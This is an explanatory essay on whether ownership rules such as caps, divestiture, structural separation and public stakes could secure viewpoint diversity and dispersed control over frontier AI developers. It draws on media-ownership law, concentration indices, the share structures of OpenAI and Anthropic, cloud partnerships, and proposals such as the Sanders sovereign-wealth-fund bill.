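# Can Rules on Who Owns AI Developers Secure Diverse Viewpoints and Dispersed Control?

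## What is an ownership rule, and what is it meant to achieve?

An ownership rule is a law that limits, requires or favours certain owners or controllers of a company or an industry. Governments have applied such rules to broadcasters, newspapers, telephone networks and oil companies. Some lawmakers and scholars now want them for frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models among the most capable of their time. Training such a model takes so much computing power, money and specialised staff that few companies attempt it. These companies supply their models to the public through chat services, and to other firms that build products on them. Supporters of ownership rules worry that much of the public will rely on a few sources to understand events, and that a few people will control a very powerful technology.

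### Ownership and control

Ownership here means a claim on a company's profits, while control means the power to decide what the company does. The two often go together, but they can be separated. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder outvotes all the other shareholders combined by 100 votes to 90. A body with no shares may have the right to appoint directors, and a lender or business partner can obtain a veto by contract. A supplier of an essential input, such as the computing power for training a model, can influence decisions by threatening to withhold it. At several frontier developers, the investors, the people who choose the board and the suppliers of computing power are different parties.

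The Associated Press (AP), the American news cooperative, was an early case of the split. In 1942 it had 1,247 members and was not meant to make a profit, so there were no earnings to claim. The members elected the directors, but the by-laws gave a member one additional vote for each $25 of AP bonds it held. A member with a $1,000 bond could therefore cast 40 more votes than a member without bonds. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that 99 members each held $1,000 or more in bonds, together over half of the total, and that the bondholder vote decided who became a director. Those directors could fine or suspend any member, with no appeal. Counting members would have made the AP look widely shared, even though about 8 percent of them held most of the bonds.

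### Kinds of ownership rule

The rules that people propose for AI developers all have older and more familiar relatives.

- An ownership cap limits how much of an industry, an audience or a company one owner may hold. A city that lets nobody hold more than three taxi licences has a cap.
- A cross-ownership limit stops the owner of one kind of business from owning another kind in the same place. A town might forbid the owner of its only bus company to buy its only taxi firm.
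- Structural separation bans one company from owning two linked businesses, typically a supplier and its customer. Some countries keep the company that runs the railway tracks from running the trains. The AI version would keep cloud computing apart from AI models.
- Divestiture is the forced sale or spin-off of a business or shareholding. When two supermarket chains merge, a competition authority may make them sell shops in towns where they were each other's only rival.
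- An ownership preference gives a class of owners an advantage in licensing, tax or purchase. A council that treats local firms' bids as 5 percent cheaper than they are is using one.
- A public stake puts part of a company in government hands. A town may own a third of its water company and appoint some of the directors.

Regulators often combine several kinds of ownership rule. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses American broadcasters, began in the early 1940s by allowing an owner only one station of each type (AM radio, FM radio or television) in a community. In 1953 it added a national cap of seven AM stations, seven FM stations and five television stations on the VHF band. When several applicants wanted the same licence, it favoured those who would spread control of the media more widely. In 1975 it barred new combinations of a daily newspaper and a broadcast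 station in the same community. It also ordered owners to divest in 16 cases where they held a community's only daily paper and either its only station or its only television station. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this history in *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), which upheld the 1975 rules. The FCC repealed the newspaper ban in 2017, and the Supreme Court let the repeal stand in 2021, according to Justia's *Media Ownership Rules and Antitrust Laws*.

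### "Diverse and antagonistic sources"

The reasoning behind media ownership rules goes back to the AP case, although that case was not about who may own a newspaper. AP's by-laws forbade members to sell news to non-members and made it harder for an existing member's competitors to join. If the competing member objected, a newcomer to New York's morning newspaper market had to pay $1,432,142.73 and then win a majority vote of the membership. Of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, 1,179, with about 83 percent of total circulation, had agreed to keep their news from non-members. The government sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute.

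The publishers replied that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of the press, shielded them. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected this argument. He reasoned that the amendment is based on the assumption that the public's welfare depends on "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources". Its ban on government censorship therefore gave private companies no right to combine to keep others from publishing.

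Later regulators drew more from this passage than the case contained. The Court approved an order that AP stop weighing competition when it admitted members, but it did not cap anyone's holdings or break up any company. The order let more newspapers print the same AP reports, which helped rival papers survive but did not by itself make their news more varied. Black also presented the value of many sources as an assumption behind the First Amendment, and he offered no finding about how ownership affects what papers print.

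The FCC nonetheless quoted the phrase as part of the "public interest" that its 1975 rules were to serve. Candeub (2008), in *Media Ownership Regulation, the First Amendment, and Democracy's Future*, argues that this was a mistake. He says it led the FCC to treat ownership limits as a kind of antitrust law for a "marketplace of ideas" and to seek the right number of independent "voices", though there was no principled way to choose one. The FCC's record partly supports him. In a 1999 rule on local television, it counted only broadcast television stations as voices, but by 2003 it was also counting newspapers, radio and the internet as contributors to local viewpoint diversity. Candeub, who had worked on several of these proceedings as an FCC lawyer, would judge ownership rules by how much political news they produce, because such news makes it easier for citizens to monitor their government.

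### Two aims

In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court described the FCC's two reasons for spreading ownership as promoting a diversity of viewpoints and preventing "undue concentration of economic power". The same two aims recur in the debate over AI. Viewpoint diversity is the range of opinions and framings that people encounter in the media or AI systems they use. Dispersed control means that no person, firm or government can direct the most powerful AI systems alone.

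The case for dispersed control is an objection to concentrated power itself, regardless of what the owners publish. Justice William O. Douglas applied it to the steel industry in his dissent in *United States v. Columbia Steel Co* (1948), a U.S. Supreme Court case about whether to stop United States Steel from buying another company's assets. He wrote that "Industrial power should be decentralized", as quoted in *Sherman Act Applications to Predation by Controlled Economy Enterprises*. In *Media Concentration*, Baker (2002) gave the undemocratic distribution of power its own heading in his case against concentrated media ownership. Someone who holds this view can favour breaking up the shared ownership of two newspapers even if they print identical opinions.

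Douglas also wrote that power over the economy belonged with the people's elected representatives, which is a different remedy from decentralising that power. If a government took a controlling stake in every frontier developer, that might satisfy this part of his dissent, but control would not be dispersed as defined here, because one government could direct all the systems.

An ownership rule can make viewpoints more diverse without dispersing control. In 1975, the FCC worried that many local owners, if told to break up their combinations of newspapers and stations, would trade stations with owners from out of town. Suppose one family owns the newspaper and the television station in one town, and a second family owns both in another. If they swap stations, each town has two media owners instead of one, so its residents may hear more varied views. But the same two families still own all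 four outlets, so control over the media as a whole is no more dispersed than before.

Conversely, control can be dispersed without giving users diverse viewpoints. Two frontier developers with entirely separate owners might train their models on much the same material, sell to the same customers and end up with systems that give similar answers. In a mixed case, a government might give under-represented groups a preference in setting up AI services that all run on one developer's model. The services might differ in tone and opinion, but the developer could alter or cut off them all. AP's members were similarly free to disagree with one another in their editorials, but they all depended on one board for much of their news.

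### What the viewpoint argument assumes

The claim that ownership rules bring more varied views is a chain of four steps:

1. The rule changes who holds control.
2. The new holders decide differently from the old ones.
3. Their different decisions produce AI systems (or newspapers, or programmes) that differ.
4. Users meet the difference.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A sale of shares does not shift control if the voting rights stay with the same people. New owners may seek the same profits from the same customers as the old ones did. A board may hold strong views that never affect the product. Evidence for a single step therefore cannot show that an ownership rule works. If, for illustration, each of the four steps held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about one case in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24).

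The FCC's 1975 decision depended mostly on the second and third steps, and the agency had little proof of either. Nearly 200 parties commented on the proposal, and some submitted studies of how newspaper owners ran their stations. The FCC found the studies inconclusive, saw no pattern of specific abuses and did not claim that jointly owned outlets necessarily expressed the same views. It relied on its own judgment that "it is unrealistic to expect true diversity from a commonly owned station-newspaper combination", which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted as rational. In a text on media pluralism, ministers of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, make the more cautious claim that ownership structures "can influence editorial policies".

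The FCC adjusted the remedy to the strength of its evidence. It thought even a small gain in diversity was worth pursuing for new licences, where nobody would lose a business, but decided that a hoped-for gain could not justify disrupting existing combinations, except in the 16 local monopolies. Another reason for restraint was its own study's finding that television stations that shared an owner with a local newspaper gave a slightly larger share of their airtime to several kinds of local programming than other stations did.

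The fourth step has become harder to take for granted since people began to get their news through online platforms. *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), a background study for a Council of Europe expert committee, uses "exposure diversity" to mean the degree to which users encounter varied information and viewpoints, rather than merely having them available. Platforms that rank content to hold attention may keep showing people what they already like. The study adds that many users read AI-generated summaries without ever opening the sources. Even if ten developers had different outlooks, a person who only ever consulted one of them would benefit little from that variety.

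Most ownership rules aim at external pluralism, which is diversity sought through many separately owned outlets or developers. Internal pluralism is diversity sought inside one organisation, through board seats, duties to present a range of views, or editorial independence. Brogi and Albanesi recount that internal pluralism came first in Europe, as a principle for public broadcasters, and that external pluralism followed when governments opened broadcasting to private companies. The European Court of Human Rights treats both as legitimate grounds for regulation. Without changing owner, a platform can also offer its users several ways of selecting content instead of one, which Brogi and Albanesi discuss as "algorithmic pluralism".

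Internal pluralism requires a single source to carry several views, which helps users who consult only that source. But it leaves control concentrated, and whoever runs the organisation can drop the arrangement unless a law or a protected body inside the company prevents it.

### What the control argument assumes

The argument for dispersed control assumes that separate owners can and will refuse or check one another. A developer that rents all its computing power from a rival is in a poor position to defy that rival, even if the two have different owners. Separate owners may also prefer to cooperate. The AP publishers owned their newspapers separately and still agreed on a scheme to shut out competitors. The court order ended the scheme by dealing with the agreement, without changing who owned the papers.

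Regulators usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), the index approaches zero when a market has many small firms of similar size and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. American agencies generally regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

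Take four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Now suppose a law splits the largest into two equal companies:

20² + 20² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 400 + 400 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 2,200

The index has fallen by 800 points. Splitting a firm into parts with shares *a* and *b* lowers the index by 2*ab*, so an even split lowers it most. A market of equal-sized firms would have an index of 3,000 with about 3.3 firms and 2,200 with about 4.5, so on paper the reform has added more than one competitor.

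But if the old company's shareholders receive shares in both halves, and the same people hold the votes in each, anyone who could direct 40 percent of the market before the split can still direct 40 percent after it. Counting the two halves as one firm, because one group controls both, would leave the index at 3,000. Common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in several competing companies, raises the same difficulty, because the standard calculation counts those companies as fully separate however much influence the investors have. The index would also stay the same if the founder who alone controlled the largest developer gave up that power to a board of nine independent people, even though control would be more dispersed.

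## Who owns the leading AI developers?

Establishing who controls an AI developer requires its list of shareholders, its voting rules and the main terms of its supply contracts. Anthropic disclosed much of this in the autumn of 2026, because American law requires a company to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. Its initial public offering (IPO) closed on 20 November and raised about $93.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately at the same price: Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron, an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD.

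Elon Musk's xAI reached the stock market through his rocket company, SpaceX. The two merged in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and SpaceX listed its shares in June. OpenAI is still private, though it also submitted a confidential draft filing in June (Wehner, 2026). In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%* still described a 2027 IPO as only a possibility.

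### Shareholders, votes and listings

The table shows ownership as of early December 2026, with dates on older figures. The entries for OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are less complete than the others because private companies disclose less.

| Developer | Main shareholders | Who holds the votes | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, 26% (October 2025); Microsoft, 24% (September 2026); staff and other investors | The foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the board | Private |
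| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4%; seven founders, roughly 13% together | The founders have a majority of the general vote; a trust elects most of the board | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
| Google (part of Alphabet) | Public investors; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Page and Brin, just over half (2025) | Nasdaq, since 2004 |
| Meta | Public investors; founder Mark Zuckerberg, about 13% (2025) | Zuckerberg, about 61% (2025) | Nasdaq, since 2012 |
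| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk; public and private investors | Musk, who had a majority before the listing | Listed since June 2026 |
| Mistral (France) | Three founders; the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, about 11% (September 2025); venture funds | No public breakdown | Private |
| Alibaba (China; Qwen models) | Public investors | Shareholders, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | New York and Hong Kong |
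| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng and his hedge fund, High-Flyer (2025) | Liang | Private |

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit received 26 percent, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that this stake fell to 25 percent in June 2026 and 24 percent in September. Microsoft has not explained the fall, but a shareholder's percentage drops whenever a company issues new shares to others, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026.

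### How votes depart from equity

Meta has two kinds of share. In round numbers, investors hold 2.2 billion shares with one vote each, and there are 340 million with ten votes each, nearly all of which belong to Zuckerberg. His stakes in the company's profits and in its votes are therefore:

340 million ÷ 2,540 million ≈ 13 percent of the equity

3,400 million ÷ 5,600 million ≈ 61 percent of the votes

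Alphabet also has a third class of shares with no votes, so it can raise money or pay staff in stock without weakening its founders' control.

Anthropic's founders reached almost the same result as Zuckerberg by a different method. The company has five classes of stock and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Buyers in the IPO received Class A shares, which have one vote each. A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent, however many there are.

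The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. For all seven founders, that adds 11.2 percent and brings their share of the general vote to about 61 percent. Together they hold roughly 1.7 billion shares and options, about 13 percent of the company.

The gap between the founders' ownership and their voting power could grow much wider. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and any four of the seven can decide an ordinary matter. A founder can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock held at the IPO before losing that vote, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If all seven did so, they would be left with about 34 million shares, or a quarter of one percent of the company, and still control a majority of the general vote. This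 is realistic, since the founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity.

That majority gives them control of only part of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and may skip some of the usual governance requirements. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

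Unlike the founders, Amazon and Google have no vote on general matters at Anthropic. Together they own 28 percent of the company, all of it in Class N stock, which has a full claim on profits but does not carry that vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two holdings at about $308 billion at the offer price.

Private contracts already cap Google's and Amazon's stakes. Google may not own more than 15 percent, according to court documents that Fortune (2026) described before the IPO. Amazon holds loan notes that it can convert into shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. It may convert them only while its stake is 12 percent or less. But Amazon can waive that limit, although it chose not to for the IPO, so the limit is much weaker than a statutory cap.

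A statutory cap on shareholdings would change little at Anthropic. If a law barred cloud companies from owning more than 10 percent of a frontier developer, Amazon and Google would have to sell about 8 percent of Anthropic between them. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) explains that these shares would become voting Class A stock when sold, but the buyers would share the same 49.9 percent of votes with everyone else. The founders and the trust would keep their current powers.

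A cap on votes would come closer to limiting the people in charge, but lawmakers would have to decide whether seven founders voting through one company count as one holder or seven. If they count as seven, each would fall well below most caps. The cap would also need to cover the right to appoint directors, because the trust controls a majority of the board but has no share of the profits.

### The cloud partnerships

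Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power over the internet, and their investments in AI developers came with contracts that covered much more than shares. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered these three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information. A year later, its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

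FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained several kinds of right in return for their money:

- They received equity, or instruments that could turn into equity, and in some cases a share of the developer's revenue.
- Some contracts entitled them to be consulted about important decisions, or restricted the developer's dealings with other companies.
- The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services.
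- The partners shared technology and information, which could include access to the models and to sensitive details of the developer's business.

Requiring a developer to spend some of an investment on the investor's own services makes part of the investment circular. If a cloud company invests $10 billion on condition that $7 billion is spent on its services, its net cost is the $3 billion the developer can spend elsewhere, plus the cost of providing the computing. The cloud company also gains a large customer that will find it expensive to leave, because moving to another provider can mean adapting software to different chips.

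The staff identified three risks to competition. The partnerships might make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of switching providers, and give the cloud companies information that their competitors lacked. The staff did not conclude that any of the deals broke the law.

Anthropic has since promised to spend more with Amazon and Google than they have invested in it. By the time of the IPO, Amazon had invested about $18 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with it by April 2036. Google had invested about $33 billion, including its private purchase alongside the IPO, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with it by July 2033. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing power, as Lichtenberg reported from the prospectus.

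The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models through their marketplaces and keep a fee on each sale. These sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that they might put their own needs for computing power first and could use what they learn from the relationship to help their rival products. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she chaired the agency, said in November that the ownership stakes created the kind of deep conflict regulators had feared.

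This is considerable potential influence for shareholders without votes, though it is easy to overstate. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A company with several suppliers can also resist any one of them more easily. Anthropic has agreements with Amazon and Google, and rents processors in two data centres from SpaceX, according to a May 2026 company announcement republished by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026). But SpaceX owns xAI, so it is also a direct competitor.

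Microsoft makes money from OpenAI through its 24 percent stake, cloud bills and a share of OpenAI's revenue. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), Microsoft took $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, or about 11 percent of Microsoft's total sales. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. Under an April 2026 agreement, these payments are capped and run until 2030, and OpenAI may use other cloud providers. In October 2025, OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If a court made Microsoft sell its stake, these contracts would stay in force unless the order dealt with them separately.

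### Investors with stakes in several rivals

The companies that supply AI developers have tended to invest in more than one of them. Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, is now also a shareholder in Anthropic. Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, promised in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Other interests in AI models |
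|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 24% | Class N shares | Develops its own models |
| Amazon | Investor since 2026 | 14.6%, without votes | Develops the Nova models |
| Google | None known | 13.4%, without votes | Develops Gemini; bought into SpaceX in 2015 |
| Nvidia | Investor | Class N shares, including $10 billion bought at the IPO | Has invested in xAI and Mistral |

Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets these stakes as hedges. If a technology company's own models fall behind, it still profits from the developer that overtook it. He suspects that the investors have avoided controlling stakes only because those would alarm regulators.

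Financial investors have also spread their money across competing developers. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital has put a reported $3 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, after earlier backing OpenAI and xAI. Large index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, are among the biggest outside shareholders of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. In China, Alibaba develops its own models and in 2024 reported owning about 36 percent of Moonshot AI, which makes the competing Kimi models.

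Some suppliers are buying whole companies. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it would acquire Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips and already owns shares in several frontier developers. It promised to keep the site open, but the purchase would give it ownership of the main place where those developers' open-weight competitors publish their models.

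### Does common ownership soften rivalry?

Economists have reason to suspect that shared ownership weakens competition. An airline that cuts its fares gains passengers partly at its competitors' expense. A shareholder who owns only that airline will welcome the gain, but one who owns shares in every airline loses on the other holdings. If managers consider what their shareholders want, companies with the same shareholders should compete less, even without any instruction or agreement.

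Researchers measure this with a modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It starts from the ordinary index and adds an amount for every pair of competitors with shareholders in common. For the effect of company *k* on the decisions of company *j*, the added amount is:

(market share of *j*) × (market share of *k*) × (Σ *v*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢₖ ÷ Σ *v*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ)

Here *v*ᵢⱼ is investor *i*'s fraction of the votes in company *j*, *p*ᵢₖ is that investor's fraction of the profits in company *k*, and Σ sums over all investors. The last bracket estimates how much *j*'s managers care about *k*'s profits compared with *j*'s own.

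If two companies each have half the market, the ordinary index is 5,000. Suppose a fund owns 10 percent of each, a different founder owns 40 percent of each, and the rest belongs to thousands of tiny shareholders whose effect on the sums is close to zero. The bracket is 0.1² ÷ (0.4² + 0.1²), or about 0.06. Each company's effect on the other adds about 147 points, so the modified index is about 5,294. If the founders sell out to tiny shareholders, the bracket becomes 0.1² ÷ 0.1², which is 1, and the index rises to 10,000, the value for a monopoly, although the fund still owns only a tenth of each company. The measure depends heavily on the assumption that the largest shareholder decides what a company does when all the others are small.

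José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied this index to American airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They combined data on fares and passengers from 2001 to 2014 with records of large investors' shareholdings, and compared each route with itself over time to remove fixed differences between routes, such as distance. Common ownership added more than 2,000 points to the index on the average route, about ten times the increase that American merger authorities then presumed likely to enhance market power. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3 to 7 percent.

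Fares and common ownership might rise together for some unrelated reason, so the study also examined a change in ownership that had nothing to do with airlines. In 2009 the investment manager BlackRock bought a competitor, Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two companies' airline holdings. Fares rose more on routes where this combination implied a larger increase in common ownership.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They pointed out that the index multiplies shareholdings by market shares, which change for many reasons that also affect fares, such as a sudden rise in demand or a competitor's withdrawal from a route. The index can therefore move with fares even if investors have no influence. When they separated the components, they found that the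 link with fares came mainly from market shares, with little sign of an effect from ownership and voting power.

Their criticism is fundamental because an effect of common ownership should appear in the part of the index that measures ownership. It leaves the airline evidence too weak to support a law against shared shareholdings in AI. It does not prove that such shareholdings are harmless everywhere, and investors in AI developers differ from airline investors in ways that could make harm either more or less likely.

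Founders' votes reduce the danger from ordinary funds. In the example above, a founder with 40 percent of each company nearly cancelled the effect of the common fund. Zuckerberg has 61 percent of the votes at Meta and no comparable stake in Google, so an index fund that wanted Meta to compete less could do little to make that happen. Class N shareholders have no general votes at Anthropic, so their fraction *v* is zero and they drop out of the calculation of how Anthropic behaves.

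Owning shares in a rival can also weaken an investor's own reason to compete with it. Suppose Google could win a customer from Anthropic by cutting the price of Gemini. If Anthropic would have made $100 in profit from that customer, Google would give up the $13.40 its shares entitled it to, and perhaps a marketplace fee. Google still has good reason to win the customer if its own profit is large enough, but slightly less reason than a company with no stake in Anthropic. This is true even if the shares carry no votes, because Google controls Gemini's price and benefits from Anthropic's profits.

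For this reason, a forced sale of the cloud companies' shares could make the market somewhat more competitive without changing who controls Anthropic. The gain would be smaller if the marketplace fees and spending commitments remained, because a cloud company also earns more from these when its competitor sells more.

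## Which ownership rules have been proposed for AI developers?

Most of the current proposals date from 2026 and come from American politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants a public fund to own half of every large AI company. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, would bar any company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for publicly chosen majorities on AI companies' boards. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, has suggested several ways to keep chips, cloud computing and models under different owners. The Trump administration has talked about taking shares in developers. Earlier, in 2024, the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies.

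| Proposal | Effect on ownership | Main aims | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | A public fund receives half of each large AI company, and AI businesses split from other businesses | Money, control | In committee since June |
| Jayapal framework | Companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, and no stakes in one another | Competition, control | Not introduced as a bill |
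| El-Sayed plan | The public fills most board seats, and large platforms sell controlling interests | Control, money | Campaign plan; he takes his seat in January |
| AI Now options | Separate owners for cloud, chips and models | Competition | Policy recommendation |
| Trump administration stakes | The government holds minority stakes | Money | Under discussion, with no deal announced |
| Justice Department request | Google sells its AI investments | Competition | Dropped in March 2025 |

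None of the proposed ownership rules has viewpoint diversity as a stated aim. Anyone who supports them for that purpose has to argue that they would lead to more varied AI systems as a side effect.

Sanders will have to introduce his bill again, because unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. In August, BillTrack50 (2026) listed him as the only sponsor and showed no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that he plans several AI bills for 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

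### Which companies the Sanders bill covers

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June as S. 4825. It would create an excise tax that companies pay in shares instead of money. Under the U.S. Senate's text of the bill, a company owes the tax if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI businesses, of which there are four kinds:

- AI data centres
- chips and other computing equipment for AI
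- "AI services", meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations
- advanced robotics

A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁵. The Treasury Secretary would adjust this threshold every year as training methods became more efficient. The threshold applies only to AI services, so Nvidia would owe the tax because of its chip sales even if it had never trained a model, and so would a large data-centre landlord or robot maker. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, similarly predicts in *An End to AI Competition?* that the tax would reach beyond the industry's leading firms. But a developer that gave its models away and earned less than $200 million from AI would owe nothing, however capable the models were.

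### Payment in new shares

A company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. It could not pay by having its owners hand over 50 existing shares instead. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each would own half as large a fraction of the company as before. The bill overrides any company rule that limits the number of shares or requires a shareholder vote to issue them. If a company underpaid, the public's stake would rise to 60 percent, or 150 new shares for every 100 old ones.

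The fund would also receive a matching share for every share the company issued later, including those it gave to staff. It would therefore always own half of the company, and half of every dollar that new investors put in would belong to it. New investors would insist on shares worth what they paid, so the earlier private shareholders would bear the loss. If a developer raised $20 billion, those shareholders would lose $10 billion in value to the fund.

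Developers would therefore have a reason to borrow instead, or to accept more financing from suppliers in return for contractual rights, which the tax would not apply to.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office put the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends but acknowledges that many AI companies do not yet make a profit. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. A fund under pressure to pay out that much each year would have a financial reason to favour fast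 growth, even where its public duties called for caution.

### How the votes would change

The new shares must match every existing class in exact proportion. This matters at companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 80 shares with one vote each and 20 shares with ten votes each, and the founder owns all 20 of the latter:

Founder: 20 × 10 = 200 votes

All votes: 80 + 200 = 280

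Founder's share: 200 ÷ 280 ≈ 71 percent

The fund then receives 80 new one-vote shares and 20 new ten-vote shares, which carry 280 votes. The total doubles to 560:

Fund: 280 ÷ 560 = 50 percent

Founder: 200 ÷ 560 ≈ 36 percent

Other shareholders: 80 ÷ 560 ≈ 14 percent

If the company could pay with 100 one-vote shares instead, the fund would own half of the company but have only 26 percent of the votes (100 of 380). The founder would still have a majority, with about 53 percent.

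At Anthropic, the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. If the company issued a second Class F share to the fund, and the two shares split that 50.1 percent equally, the founders' total would fall from about 61 percent to about 31 percent. The fund's effect on Anthropic's board is harder to predict, because a trust elects most of the directors. The bill counts only stock and partnership interests as equity, so the fund would receive matching stock if the trust's power comes from a class of stock, but would get no part of that power if it comes from a contract.

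### What half the votes can do

With exactly 50 percent of the votes, the fund can block any proposal that needs a majority, because the other shareholders together can reach only half. The fund's own votes also reach only half, so it needs at least one other shareholder's support to pass a proposal.

This assumes that everyone votes, and small shareholders often do not. If half of the other shareholders' 80 votes in the example went unused, the fund would have 280 of the 520 votes cast, or about 54 percent. It could then win alone wherever the rules count only votes cast. But American company law typically requires a majority of all existing votes for a merger, so the unused votes would not help the fund there.

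Managers, supervised by the board, make most decisions about an AI system without a shareholder vote, including how to train it and when to release it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each board. Under the bill's looser wording, the fund would elect as many directors as its shares allow. On an evenly divided board, the fund's directors could block a new budget or the appointment of a chief executive, but they could not order a safety test without another director's support. A tie would also leave existing decisions in place, so the board could not revoke any authority managers already had to release a model.

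### Who would cast the public's votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would vote the shares and choose the fund's directors. The president would appoint four commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House, all subject to Senate confirmation. Some seats would require particular backgrounds, such as labour, AI, privacy or the management of a large public fund. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

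Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Courts might not uphold that protection. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies they oversaw, or work for one in the five years after leaving. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

The fund's directors would pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit without being sued by shareholders. Ordinarily, directors who knowingly sacrifice the company's interests risk a lawsuit. The protection would also cover decisions of the whole board that follow the fund's goals, so private directors who voted with the fund would be protected too.

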